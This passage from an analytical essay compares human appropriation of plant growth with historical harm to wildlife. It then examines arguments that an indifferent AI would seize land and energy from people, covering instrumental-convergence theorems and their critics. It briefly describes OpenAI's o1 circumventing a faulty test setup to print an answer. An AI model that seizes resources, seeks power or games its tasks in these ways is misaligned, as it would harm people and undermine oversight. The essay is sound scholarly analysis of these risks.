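The substitutes also caused damage. Some of the first were hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which deplete ozone less than CFCs do but also warm the climate. Their release during the manufacture of some plastics is one reason Steinmann and colleagues found a weaker correlation for plastics. Hydrofluorocarbons, which came later, have almost no effect on ozone, but many warm the climate strongly, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut their use too.

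The ozone case is a clear exception to the idea that intentions hardly change harm per unit. But the conditions were favourable, because relatively few companies made the chemicals, affordable substitutes became available, and ozone loss threatened everyone, including the people who negotiated the treaty. The case is weaker evidence of what governments will do for bystanders who have no say, such as wild animals.

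Food is harder to replace than a refrigerant. A tonne of wheat always contains a tonne of plant matter, so farmers can reduce only the other plant growth that they prevent or destroy to produce it.

### More food and money per tonne of plant growth

Decoupling is relative when resource use grows more slowly than output, and absolute when resource use falls while output grows. Figures from Krausmann and colleagues show relative decoupling from 1910 to 2005, when HANPP grew by 116 percent while population grew by 274 percent and economic output by 1,655 percent.

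The impact formula splits this growth into three factors. Population rose 3.7-fold, output per person rose 4.7-fold, and HANPP per dollar fell by 88 percent, from 2.5 to 0.3 kilograms of carbon. Multiplying these changes gives the 2.2-fold rise in HANPP (3.74 × 4.69 × 0.123 = 2.16).

Most of the fall in HANPP per dollar happened because food and timber became a smaller part of the economy. HANPP per dollar falls when a country adds a software industry, even if its farmers change nothing.

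HANPP per tonne of harvest is more informative about farming and forestry. In the first half of the twentieth century, people appropriated about 2.1 tonnes of plant growth for every tonne they extracted for use. By 2005 the ratio was 1.6. At the old ratio, the 2005 harvest would have required appropriating about 19 billion tonnes of carbon instead of 14.8 billion.

Krausmann and colleagues attribute this improvement overwhelmingly to higher crop yields. Yields rose enough to make total conversion loss on cropland slightly lower in 2005 than in 1910, even though the cropped area was larger. The rise in yields met 49 percent of the growth in people's consumption of plant matter since 1910. The team found no evidence of comparable gains on pasture and assumed there were none.

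The total harvest nevertheless grew at almost exactly the same rate as population. The average person ate more and used more timber for purposes other than fuel, but burned less wood because fossil fuels replaced it. Part of the decoupling from plant growth was therefore a switch to fossil fuels, which do a different kind of damage.

A falling ratio can also be a sign of poverty. In Africa, HANPP per person fell from 5.8 to 2.6 tonnes of carbon a year, faster than in most regions. Krausmann and colleagues do not consider this a good sign, because yields stayed low while people kept fewer livestock per person and imported more food. Plant growth lost to land conversion also rose faster there than in any other region.

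### The costs of higher yields

Farmers raised yields with inputs that cause damage HANPP does not measure. People have doubled the amount of reactive nitrogen (the forms that plants can use) in the environment, and much of it comes from fertiliser. Crops take up only part of the nitrogen in fertiliser, and some of the rest washes into rivers and coastal waters, where it feeds algal blooms.

Worldwide, farming uses much less fossil energy than its harvest contains. By 2005, agriculture and fertiliser production used about 13 exajoules a year, while crops and their residues contained 155 exajoules, about twelve times as much and up from 41 exajoules in 1910. Haberl and colleagues pointed out that some industrial farmers nevertheless put in more energy than they harvest.

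Pesticide use tends to rise with fertiliser use. *Spatial patterns of global land management intensity* (Saxena, Brown and colleagues, 2026) leaves pesticides out of its map of farming intensity because the correlation is close enough to make them redundant. It classifies 44 percent of the world's cropland as intensively managed, which for crops means at least 100 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year.

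As a result, it is unclear whether farmers now do less harm per tonne of crops than they did a century ago. HANPP per tonne of harvest fell by 24 percent, from 2.1 to 1.6 tonnes. If fertiliser, pesticides and larger fields raised the harm from each tonne of HANPP by more than 31 percent, harm per tonne of harvest went up (0.76 × 1.31 is about 1). Nobody has measured harm per tonne of HANPP over that period, because doing so would require long records of wildlife on farmland in most of the world.

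### Imported food and displaced harm

A country can lower the HANPP on its own territory by importing more food. To detect this, researchers work out how much HANPP went into making each product and assign it to the country where people consume the product. *Product level dataset on embodied human appropriation of net primary production* (Roux, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) uses this method. If Brazilian farmers grow soybeans, German farmers feed them to pigs and Austrians eat the pork, the HANPP from the soybeans counts towards Austria's consumption.

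Territorial and consumption-based accounting can give very different results for the same country. *Demand-side insights for steering human appropriation of net primary productivity* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that internationally traded products accounted for 30 percent of the world's HANPP in 2017. Consumption in Japan required 430 percent more HANPP than occurred on Japanese territory, and consumption in China required 48 percent more than occurred on Chinese territory. Consumption required 33 percent less than the territorial figure in Brazil, and 61 percent less in Australia and Canada.

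A region can appear to reduce its HANPP when it has shifted some of it elsewhere, as the European Union did. Kastner, Erb and Haberl (2015) found in *Global Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production for Biomass Consumption* that the HANPP from farm products that member states produced for their own consumption fell by about an eighth between 1986 and 2007. HANPP from imports rose by more, so the total behind the EU's consumption increased slightly. The imported share rose from 29 to 41 percent, though this includes trade between member states.

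Where a country's imports come from matters too, because producers in some regions appropriate far more plant growth per tonne of product.

| Producing region, 2007 | Tonnes of HANPP per tonne of crops and wood |
|---|---|
| North America | 3.9 |
| Eastern Asia | 3.9 |
| European Union | 4.3 |
| World | 6.1 |
| South America | 8.0 |
| Oceania | 12.0 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 17.4 |

These ratios are higher than the 1.6 from Krausmann and colleagues because Kastner and colleagues divide by crops and wood, leaving out the grass that animals graze. A region with many cattle on poor pasture therefore has a high ratio even if its crop farmers are efficient. If an EU country stops growing a crop and buys it from a place with much lower yields, its own HANPP falls while the world's rises. Trade can also lower the world's HANPP when a country buys from more efficient producers.

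Comparing the territorial and consumption accounts over time can reveal displacement. Between 2004 and 2017, HANPP on China's territory stayed about the same while the HANPP behind its consumption rose considerably, so land elsewhere supplied the increase. In the United States, both figures fell although people consumed more goods and services. In Japan, the territorial figure was stable and the consumption figure fell, mainly because producers in the countries it imports from reduced their HANPP per dollar of output.

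The American and Japanese figures suggest absolute decoupling that displacement does not explain, but they depend on how Wang and colleagues trace trade. The researchers follow payments between industries and combine all of agriculture into eight sectors. They treat a dollar's worth of any product from one country's sector as if it took the same amount of plant growth, so the estimate can move in the wrong direction when a country shifts its purchases between products within a sector.

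Even a real fall in HANPP does not necessarily mean less harm. *Resource footprints and their ecosystem consequences* argues that policymakers should consider how consumption affects ecosystems, as well as the pressure it creates. If an importer replaces a tonne of plant growth from a European wheat field with half a tonne from newly cleared rainforest, the importer's HANPP falls, but it may endanger more species.

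### Whether the world as a whole is decoupling

For bystanders, total damage matters more than damage per dollar, and global evidence up to 2026 shows only relative decoupling from land and plant growth. According to United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization figures cited by Saxena and colleagues, farm output grew by more than 45 percent between 2000 and 2020 while cropland expanded by less than 10 percent. Output per hectare therefore rose by about a third, but farmers still used more land. Matej and colleagues report a lower HANPP total for 2020 than earlier accounts did, but they count lost growth differently, so the lower total is not evidence of a fall. World energy use reached a record in 2025.

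Wang and colleagues also projected HANPP to 2050 under five scenarios for population and income. They assumed that HANPP per dollar of each kind of product would keep changing at its recent pace. HANPP rose in every scenario. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries accounted for 40 percent of the HANPP behind the world's consumption in 2017, and their projected share for 2050 was 48 to 62 percent. HANPP grew most slowly in two scenarios, mainly because they assume that the economy grows slowly and that poor countries stay further behind, rather than because of progress in farming.

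## Historical cases where harm did not follow resource use

Some of the largest losses of wildlife happened when people took very little plant growth, and some animals have recovered where people take a great deal. These cases test the claim that capture predicts harm better than intentions do. Testing it requires distinguishing four attitudes people can have to a wild animal. Whalers want the animal itself, shepherds who poison wolves want the animal gone, and a park ranger wants the animals kept. The farmer who ploughs a meadow doesn't care about the voles in it, so of these animals only the voles are bystanders in the strict sense.

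### Large mammals before farming

Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and rhinoceroses. Only 11 survived to the year 1000, and most of the losses occurred in the last 50,000 years. Losses were moderate in Africa and southern Asia, severe in the Americas and nearly total in Australia. Very few small mammals, insects or plants died out.

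The people alive at the time ate a tiny share of the world's plant growth. Nobody knows how many there were, but five million is probably too high for most of the period. At 100 watts of food each, five million people would have used 0.0005 terawatts. Potential plant growth on land is worth about 73 terawatts today, so their food would have been about 0.0007 percent of it. Plants grew less in the ice age, but even if growth was half as much, the share would have been only about 0.0014 percent.

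Hunters also depended on what their prey ate. If large mammals turn about 2 percent of their food into new flesh and hunters eat half of that, each unit of meat requires 100 units of plants. People who ate only meat would then have needed 50 gigawatts of plant food, or 0.07 percent.

Fire could account for more of foragers' appropriation than food. Many foragers burn vegetation to drive game or to attract animals to the fresh grass that follows. If every band of 25 people had burned 10 square kilometres a year, the fires would have covered 2 million square kilometres annually, about 1.5 percent of the ice-free land. The real area is unknown, and lightning would have burned some of it anyway. On these assumptions, people took at most a tenth of the share of plant growth they take now.

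Those are yearly shares, which add up over 50,000 years. At 0.07 percent a year, the hunters' total equals about 34 full years of the world's plant growth. Between 1910 and 2005, when the human share rose from 13 to 25 percent, people took about 18 years' worth. Svenning and colleagues put the number of lost mammal species of 100 kilograms or more at 134, and very few have died out since 1910, so the hunters still did far more harm per unit of plant growth taken. But if they burned 1.5 percent of the land every year, their total would be several hundred years of growth, which could remove most of that difference. The yearly share is a better guide to whether animals ran short of food, because plants grow back and the hunters left at least 98 percent of each year's growth.

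*Changing NPP consumption patterns in the Holocene* estimates that the extinctions freed 2.2 to 5.3 percent of the world's plant growth, far more than the hunters needed. According to *Agricultural net primary production in relation to that liberated by the extinction* (2010), this would have been enough to sustain all human farming until about 320 years ago. People now use about six times as much plant growth as the extinct animals did.

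A few hunters can wipe out a large species because large animals breed slowly. If a population of a million can grow by at most 4 percent a year and hunters kill 5 percent, it shrinks by 1 percent a year and is gone in about 1,400 years. If they kill 4.1 percent, extinction takes about 14,000 years, and no generation would notice the decline. Rabbits breed fast enough to replace such losses easily. A large species may keep declining even after it becomes scarce, because hunters who live mainly on deer can still kill the occasional mammoth. Computer models of hunting that Svenning and colleagues cite also predict that the largest species die out first.

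### The dispute over climate

The Ice Age extinctions count against the claim that harm follows resource use only if people caused them, and researchers have argued about that for two centuries. Some blame bursts of rapid warming between 56,000 and 12,000 years ago, or long-term drying in some regions. In one model, the area with a suitable climate for woolly mammoths shrank greatly.

Svenning and colleagues reply that earlier ice ages were at least as harsh and did not selectively kill large animals. Relatives of elephants had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million. Most of the species that died out lived in temperate or tropical regions, where warming should not have ruined their habitat, and some had very broad diets. According to studies of their tusks, mastodons (also relatives of elephants) matured at younger ages in their last thousand years, whereas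 starvation would have made them mature later.

The timing also fits human arrival better than any single change in climate. Large animals disappeared from Australia mostly between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, from the Americas mostly after 20,000 years ago, from Madagascar about 1,000 years ago and from New Zealand about 600 years ago. Researchers can track the decline through spores of fungi that grow on dung. At one Australian site, the spores became scarce 41,000 years ago, when the climate was stable.

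Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared the losses country by country and found that their severity followed the history of human settlement. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructs the past numbers of 139 surviving species from their genomes and finds that 91 percent of them declined. These declines became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago and fit the spread of people better than changes in climate. Both studies share researchers with the 2024 review, so they are not fully independent of it.

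People were probably the main cause of the late Quaternary extinctions of large animals worldwide, but the evidence about how they caused them is much weaker in Australia than in the Americas. Archaeologists have found no kill sites in Australia, and *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, which analyses 659 fossil ages, concludes that the large animals vanished about 13,500 years after people arrived. That delay rules out a quick slaughter, but hunting very slightly above what the populations could sustain would take about that long to wipe them out.

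Some species that depended on the hunted animals also disappeared, though hunters had no reason to want them gone. They included large dung beetles, a large vampire bat, several big scavenging birds in the Americas and the only known Australian vulture.

### Whales

Industrial whaling is a better-documented case of people wanting the animal itself. It began in the mid-1800s with inventions such as the exploding harpoon. Blue, fin, humpback and sperm whales had made up about 80 percent of the mass of marine mammals, according to Pinnock. The total mass of marine mammals has fallen by about 70 percent since the 1850s, and some populations declined much more. *The Impact of Whaling on the Ocean Carbon Cycle* reports that blue whales in the Southern Ocean declined by more than 99 percent.

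Whaling was always a small part of the world economy, and the quantities it took were small too. The same paper estimates that it removed 17 million tonnes of carbon from the sea. People now appropriate that much carbon in plant growth on land in about 13 hours. Even if each tonne of whale took a thousand tonnes of algae to grow, a century of whaling would have taken well under 1 percent of the sea's plant growth in that time.

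The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in 1986. Since then, the total mass of marine mammals has risen moderately, while the world's energy use has grown to a record. Most assessed populations of large whales are growing by around 6 percent a year. At that rate, a population that has lost 99 percent of its members needs about 80 years to return to its former size, so recovery is far from complete. *Recovery Trends in Marine Mammal Populations* notes that some populations have not recovered at all.

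The moratorium on commercial whaling is only moderate evidence of concern for whales, because governments gave up little by agreeing to it. By 1986, whalers had few large whales left to catch, and manufacturers had replaced whale oil with petroleum products and vegetable oils.

Hunting continues where people still depend on wild animals. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* estimates that people in the region ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022. That is more than half the estimated 2 million tonnes that all mammals in the region's forests weighed in 2000. According to the paper, this is probably unsustainable for the large and medium-sized mammals that villagers hunt most. The meat contains about 0.2 million tonnes of carbon, less than 0.002 percent of HANPP.

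### Wolves in Europe

Europeans tried for centuries to get rid of wolves to protect livestock, a campaign recounted in the veterinary paper *Physiological Responses and Safety Evaluation of Combined Fremont™ Snare and Medetomidine–Ketamine–Acepromazine Immobilization*. By the 1970s, only about 100 wolves remained in Italy. Governments then reversed their policy and protected wolves under national laws, the Bern Convention (a European wildlife treaty) and the EU's Habitats Directive.

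Di Bernardi, Chapron and colleagues (2025), in *Continuing recovery of wolves in Europe*, estimate that at least 21,500 wolves lived in Europe by 2022, including 19,000 in the European Union. They report a 58 percent increase over a decade, from 12,000, which matches the EU figure but not the continental total. Germany had one pack in 2000 and 184 in 2022.

Wolves multiplied in the region where people take the largest share of plant growth, 36 percent. The share people took hardly changed during that time, since it had levelled off in Western industrial countries in the 1980s, but the rules on killing wolves did change.

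But some land use changed in the wolves' favour. People left mountain villages for the cities, forest grew back on their fields, and deer and wild boar increased, giving wolves more cover and food. Europe could abandon that land partly because it had shifted some of its appropriation abroad. Di Bernardi and colleagues accept that these changes helped, but they think the recovery would not have happened without government laws and funding.

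Wolf numbers in Europe suggest that the amount of land people use is not decisive. Norway is much more thinly populated than Germany, yet it has fewer than 100 wolves and Germany has more than 1,000. Norway's government has set very low targets for its wolf population, and hunters shoot wolves to meet them.

Keeping wolves costs Europe little relative to its wealth. Wolves in the EU kill about 56,000 of 279 million domestic animals a year, or 0.02 percent. European countries pay 17 million euros a year in compensation, roughly 800 euros per wolf. Fences, guard dogs and monitoring cost extra, and the losses fall on relatively few farmers. Those farmers have political allies, and in June 2025 the EU downgraded the wolf from strict protection to a status that permits regulated hunting. *Europeans support large carnivore recovery while opposing both further population growth*, based on a survey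 of 10,807 EU residents before the change, found that they opposed both hunting and further growth in large carnivore populations.

Europe's beavers and bison have also each increased more than 160-fold since the early 1960s, and its red deer and wild boar more than fourfold, according to figures in Svenning and colleagues. People had hunted most of these species heavily, so ending or limiting the killing helped them a lot. Wolves can also live almost anywhere and eat many kinds of prey. Laws against shooting do much less for species with narrow habitat needs, such as a bird that nests only in unploughed steppe.

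### What conservation achieves and costs

Recoveries like the wolf's attract attention, so they could make protection look more effective than it is. Langhammer, Bull and colleagues (2024), in *The positive impact of conservation action*, collected 186 studies that compared what happened under some form of conservation with what happened, or would have happened, without it. Many measured several species or other outcomes, giving 665 trials in all.

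| Result compared with no action | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Wildlife or habitat improved, and did better | 45.4% |
| It declined, but more slowly | 20.6% |
| It improved, but by less | 11.6% |
| It declined, and did worse | 20.6% |
| No difference | 1.8% |

Conservation helped in two thirds of the trials and made things worse in almost a third. For example, workers in India caused an invasive alga to spread by pulling it out. Removing or controlling invasive species had the largest average benefits. Protected areas had a clear but much smaller effect.

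Deliberate efforts to help wildlife can reduce harm without reducing resource use. When conservationists remove invasive rats from an island, for example, local seabirds can recover even though people take as much plant growth as before.

The trials are not a representative sample. Half of the studies came from Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and the median study covered less than five years. Researchers are also more likely to evaluate a project carefully if it has money and competent staff. The team found little sign that journals had left out unfavourable results, but a test of published studies can't detect projects that nobody evaluated.

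According to Langhammer and colleagues, the world spends more than 121 billion dollars a year on conservation. That is about 15 dollars per person, or a tenth of a percent of the world economy. Governments estimated the shortfall at 700 billion dollars a year in the biodiversity framework they adopted in 2022. Current spending therefore covers about 15 percent of the estimated need, though even the full amount would be less than 1 percent of the world economy. Some of the money also buys clean water, fish stocks and tourism for people. Judging by these budgets, people seem willing to pay to spare other species when it costs them little, but they pay far less than would be enough.

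### Which causes do the most damage

The cases look different when arranged by the share of plant growth that people took. The shares come from different accounts, and those for the first two are rough upper limits.

| Case | Main attitude | Share taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whales, 1850s to 1986 | Wanting the animal | Under 1% of growth at sea | Marine mammals lost most of their mass |
| Large mammals before farming | Wanting the animal | 1.5% | 46 of the 57 largest plant-eaters died out |
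| Wolves in Italy, 1970s | Wanting it gone | About 20% | About 100 left |
| Wolves in Europe, 2022 | Wanting it kept | 36% | At least 21,500 and rising |
| Wildlife on African cropland | Not caring | 72% | Birds and mammals eat 41% of what they used to |

Attitudes alone would predict the outcomes of these cases fairly well, while the share of biosphere productivity that people appropriated would predict them badly. But nearly all of these cases were included because they are exceptions, so they don't show how often that share fails to predict harm.

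A wider survey, *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues, 2022), screened 45,162 studies and used the 163 that compared at least two causes of loss. It ranked the causes by how consistently each accounted for more loss than those it was compared with, so that a cause would not rank high merely because scientists had studied it more.

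Changes in the use of land and sea ranked first. Direct exploitation, which includes hunting, fishing, logging and the wildlife trade, ranked second, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pollution was third, ahead of climate change and invasive species. Land use was clearly ahead of exploitation on land, while at sea exploitation came first and climate change second. Nearly 30 percent of the individual comparisons went against the overall order.

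Land-use change mostly harms animals that nobody is trying to kill, and it tends to rise with appropriation. It ranks as the most important cause of harm on land, which supports the claim about indifference. Accounts of plant growth miss much of the second most important cause, direct exploitation. These two categories don't exactly separate indifference from intent, because direct exploitation also harms animals that nobody is targeting. Logging harms the birds that live in the trees, and fishing crews catch many animals they have no use for. Most of the studies also look only at changes since 1970, and a ranking for the ice age would probably put hunting first.

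### Whether capture sets the long-run pressure

A defender of the claim can reply that these cases only show that harm per unit of captured productivity varies, while the amount captured determines the pressure in the long run. Farmers need land every year, so governments can't end that pressure with a single ban, as they can with whaling. *LIFE*, a paper on mapping extinction risk, cites IUCN Red List figures that agriculture threatens 70 percent of land vertebrate species and logging 46 percent (presumably of the species already at risk). It predicts that land-use change will remain the largest threat for at least the next few decades. Protection also becomes harder as people use more land. Europeans could let wolves return, for example, because there was forest for them to live in.

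Without a time scale, the reply fits any outcome, because a defender can attribute every exception to harm per unit. Hunters probably took a tiny share of plant growth for tens of thousands of years, and the largest animals died out anyway, so their low use did not protect these animals even in the long run.

Defining the resource as whatever people take would make whalers' capture enormous, since they took most of the great whales. But the claim that harm follows resource use would then be trivially true of hunting, because taking a whale and killing it are the same event, and the claim would no longer be about side effects.

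A better argument is that the power to do harm grows with resource use. The industrial economy, which runs on coal and oil, produced the ships and harpoon guns that let crews hunt the fastest whales. It also produced substitutes for whale oil and funds payments to farmers who lose sheep to wolves. Greater power gave people more options in how they treated animals, and their intentions decided much of what they did.

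This applies to animals that people notice. Most species are insects and other small creatures that nobody hunts and no law protects by name. *Ongoing over-exploitation and delayed responses to environmental change highlight the urgency* reports that people have modified at least 70 percent of the land. For a beetle living there, how much habitat farmers and loggers leave probably matters more than what people want for wildlife.

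## The argument that an indifferent AI would harm people by taking resources

Writers on AI risk argue that people could one day depend on whatever land and energy machines leave them. No existing machine can take these resources against people's will, so the argument rests on reasoning about goals and incentives rather than on past cases.

### Four premises

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would have reasons to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and gather resources, almost whatever their goals were. More metal and energy would help a system that makes paperclips, and more laboratories would help one seeking a cure for cancer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, mention a case imagined by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis,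 a conjecture about prime numbers, uses up the Earth to build supercomputers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that the same intermediate goals are useful for many different final goals. Bostrom also argued that intelligence doesn't determine goals, so a very intelligent machine might have no goal but making paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the argument its best-known wording, which Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Divergence*: the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

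The part of the argument that concerns resources has four premises:

1. A capable AI has a goal to which people's welfare makes no difference.
2. More land, energy or matter would help it reach that goal.
3. It can take these things, and people can't stop it.
4. Taking them yields more than it costs.

If all four premises are true, the AI takes the resources and people lose what they live on. Lawfare's review of the 2025 book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The answers could undermine the premise that the AI is indifferent or the premise that people can't stop it.

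*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI to treat people as obstacles, because people might switch it off or build a rival to it. An AI that killed people to prevent this would be treating them as targets, much as shepherds treated wolves. The four premises describe the case where people are bystanders, and the comparison with the farmer and the voles applies only to that case.

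### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares stated the resource argument mathematically to answer people who expect a powerful AI to leave humanity alone, either because resources are so abundant elsewhere or because it would gain more from trade than from conflict.

Their model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. An agent has a stock of resources and decides at every step how much to send to each region and what to do there. An action may use up resources, give them back or produce new ones, and some actions are possible only with enough resources. The agent scores each region's final state and chooses the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score.

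The proofs rely on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a plan for one region that gives back everything it borrows and yields something extra along the way. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to build but later supply more than they took. The two researchers prove three results:

- If the agent is indifferent to a region and can have a cheap lunch there without disturbing its best plan for the other regions, then at least one of the best overall plans takes resources from that region.
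- If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.
- This remains true for an agent that cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state can matter to it.

Suppose an AI scores one point for each calculation it finishes. It has enough energy for 100 calculations, and solar panels in a nearby valley would raise the total to 150. If the AI is indifferent to the valley, every best plan uses the valley's energy. If the difference between the best and worst states of the valley is worth 30 points to the AI, every best plan still uses that energy, because the panels add 50 points. If the difference is worth 60 points, the proof no longer applies, and the AI may do better by leaving the valley alone.

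The theorems show only that the agent takes something from the region, and putting a single solar panel on a barren hillside would count as taking something. Whether the inhabitants suffer depends on how much the agent takes and how it does so.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world to show how thoroughly an agent might strip a region it is indifferent to. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can permanently burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, but 1s count for more in some regions than in others. If a region of ten bits counts for nothing and there are at least ten 0s elsewhere, every best plan burns at least nine of that region's bits.

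An agent that cares about the region doesn't necessarily save its inhabitants. If the agent values the region's 1s, it turns the region's bits into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. Inhabitants who needed a particular mixture of 0s and 1s lose it either way.

### What the model takes for granted

The agent in the toy world burns every bit in the region only because it can use all the energy. If there were only three 0s elsewhere, it could burn three bits and leave the other seven, since it would have no use for more energy.

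Many goals are limited in this way. Gallow imagines an AI whose only aim is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. Yudkowsky replies, in an essay that MIRI republished, that AI companies will not be content with such systems. He argues that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. He also expects a complicated set of goals to include at least one that a little more energy would always serve. He cites a 2024 security test as evidence that training AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. A fault had kept the target program from starting, and OpenAI's o1 model found a way to start a copy that printed the answer.

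The model also assumes that extraction yields more resources than it uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that this would be true on Earth. An average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries about 100 million joules in plant matter. The figure for plant matter agrees well with the 450 billion tonnes of carbon in the world's vegetation. At 37 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, that vegetation holds about 17,000 exajoules, so burning every plant on land would supply the world's present energy use for 28 years.

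An AI could burn the plants only once, however, and sunlight delivers as much energy to the same land in a week or two. The land would therefore be more valuable to the AI than the plants on it. Plants store less than 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches the land, while a good solar panel turns about a fifth into electricity.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that an AI wouldn't need to choose between the Earth and the asteroids. It could use both, as long as it gained more resources from the Earth than it used to get them. This argument is strongest for an AI with plenty of machines. While machines are scarce, any machine working in an inhabited valley can't be used elsewhere, so an AI would start with the places that give the best return for the least trouble.

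The agent in the model treats the people in a region as part of that region's state, so they play no active part. It also knows in advance how every action will turn out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect such an agent to trade with people as long as trade gains it more than force would. They also acknowledge that no real system can find the best possible plan, so the theorems don't establish when a real AI would start to act this way.

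### Whether most goals favour taking resources

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, agrees that an AI with no concern for people would treat them badly but finds this unsurprising, since people who care little about the welfare of coffee beans grind them every morning. The model doesn't show how much weight an AI would give to the region where people live. Thorstad argues that the AI's designers would presumably choose that weight and could easily make it large. They could also have the AI estimate how likely people are to judge an action morally catastrophic and rule out actions that seem too risky.

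This objection challenges only the premise that the AI is indifferent, so the proof about an indifferent agent still holds. The remedy may also be harder than the objection suggests, because designers would have to get the AI to value the right thing. In the row-of-bits world, for example, putting more weight on a region gives its inhabitants more 1s, whether or not they want them.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims about power: that it would help many agents, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but have no reason to ruin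 anyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that countries can seek power without destroying all their rivals, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

Thorstad thinks language models are less likely than simpler systems to pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the consequences, because they understand what people mean. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it declined to give everyone tumours for research. But an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do when it has a task to finish and something to gain. Experiments on AI agents can test this more directly.

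Gallow models complete ignorance of an AI's goals by giving each possible future a random degree of desirability, with no future favoured over any other. In this model, an AI choosing between seizing a valley and leaving it alone is equally likely to prefer either, because for every set of desires that favours seizing the valley, an equally probable opposite set favours leaving it.

Gallow does find some convergence when choices come in a sequence. Suppose an AI with random goals sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so nine times in ten it waits. An AI with random goals is therefore more likely to choose actions that keep later choices open. It is also more likely to choose plans that leave less to chance and, in many situations, to keep its present goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*,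 however, argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

An agent that tends to keep its choices open won't necessarily tend to stay alive or gather resources. For example, if surviving a round of Russian roulette gives the agent another choice and refusing to play ends the game, an agent with random goals will tend to play. Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources and concludes that the thesis of instrumental convergence is "mostly false".

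The even odds in Gallow's model arise because the AI may like or dislike seizing the valley for its own sake. If it cares only about final results, however, extra resources can only add to the results it can reach. Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis along these lines in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, measuring power by the range of outcomes, and of odds on outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, as a supply of energy or money roughly does, any agent with real preferences will choose it, even at some sacrifice or risk.

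Real choices usually involve giving something up, and then it can be impossible to tell which option brings more power. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to a half, leaving a one-in-six chance of each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest will take the first option, while an agent that wants one outcome and is unhappy with the rest will take the second. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't predict which option it will choose.

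Near-absolute power is an exception. Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents of this kind unless they can already count on a very good outcome or would lose a lot by trying. Instrumental convergence predicts little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can get much of it.

An agent can also gain power without taking any from others. If several friends always give in to one another, each has complete power over the pizza order. But farmland can't satisfy everyone this way, because a field completely covered with solar panels grows no wheat.

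*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds a more basic objection. The argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and the paper finds that the leading accounts don't support a dangerous form of convergence.

Together, the critics have shown that ignorance about an AI's goals is a poor basis for predicting that it will seize resources. Their objections are weaker against a prediction based on what companies build. Companies train AI systems to finish difficult tasks, and energy and computing power help with many of these. Tarsney also notes that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be enough to worry about.

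### The price of a little sunlight

Some people expect even an indifferent AI to spare the Earth because the Earth is so small a part of what it could use. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres and its distance from the Sun about 150 million kilometres. The share of the Sun's output that it intercepts is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere at that distance:

(6,400)² ÷ (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

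If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would reduce the energy it collected by about one part in two billion.

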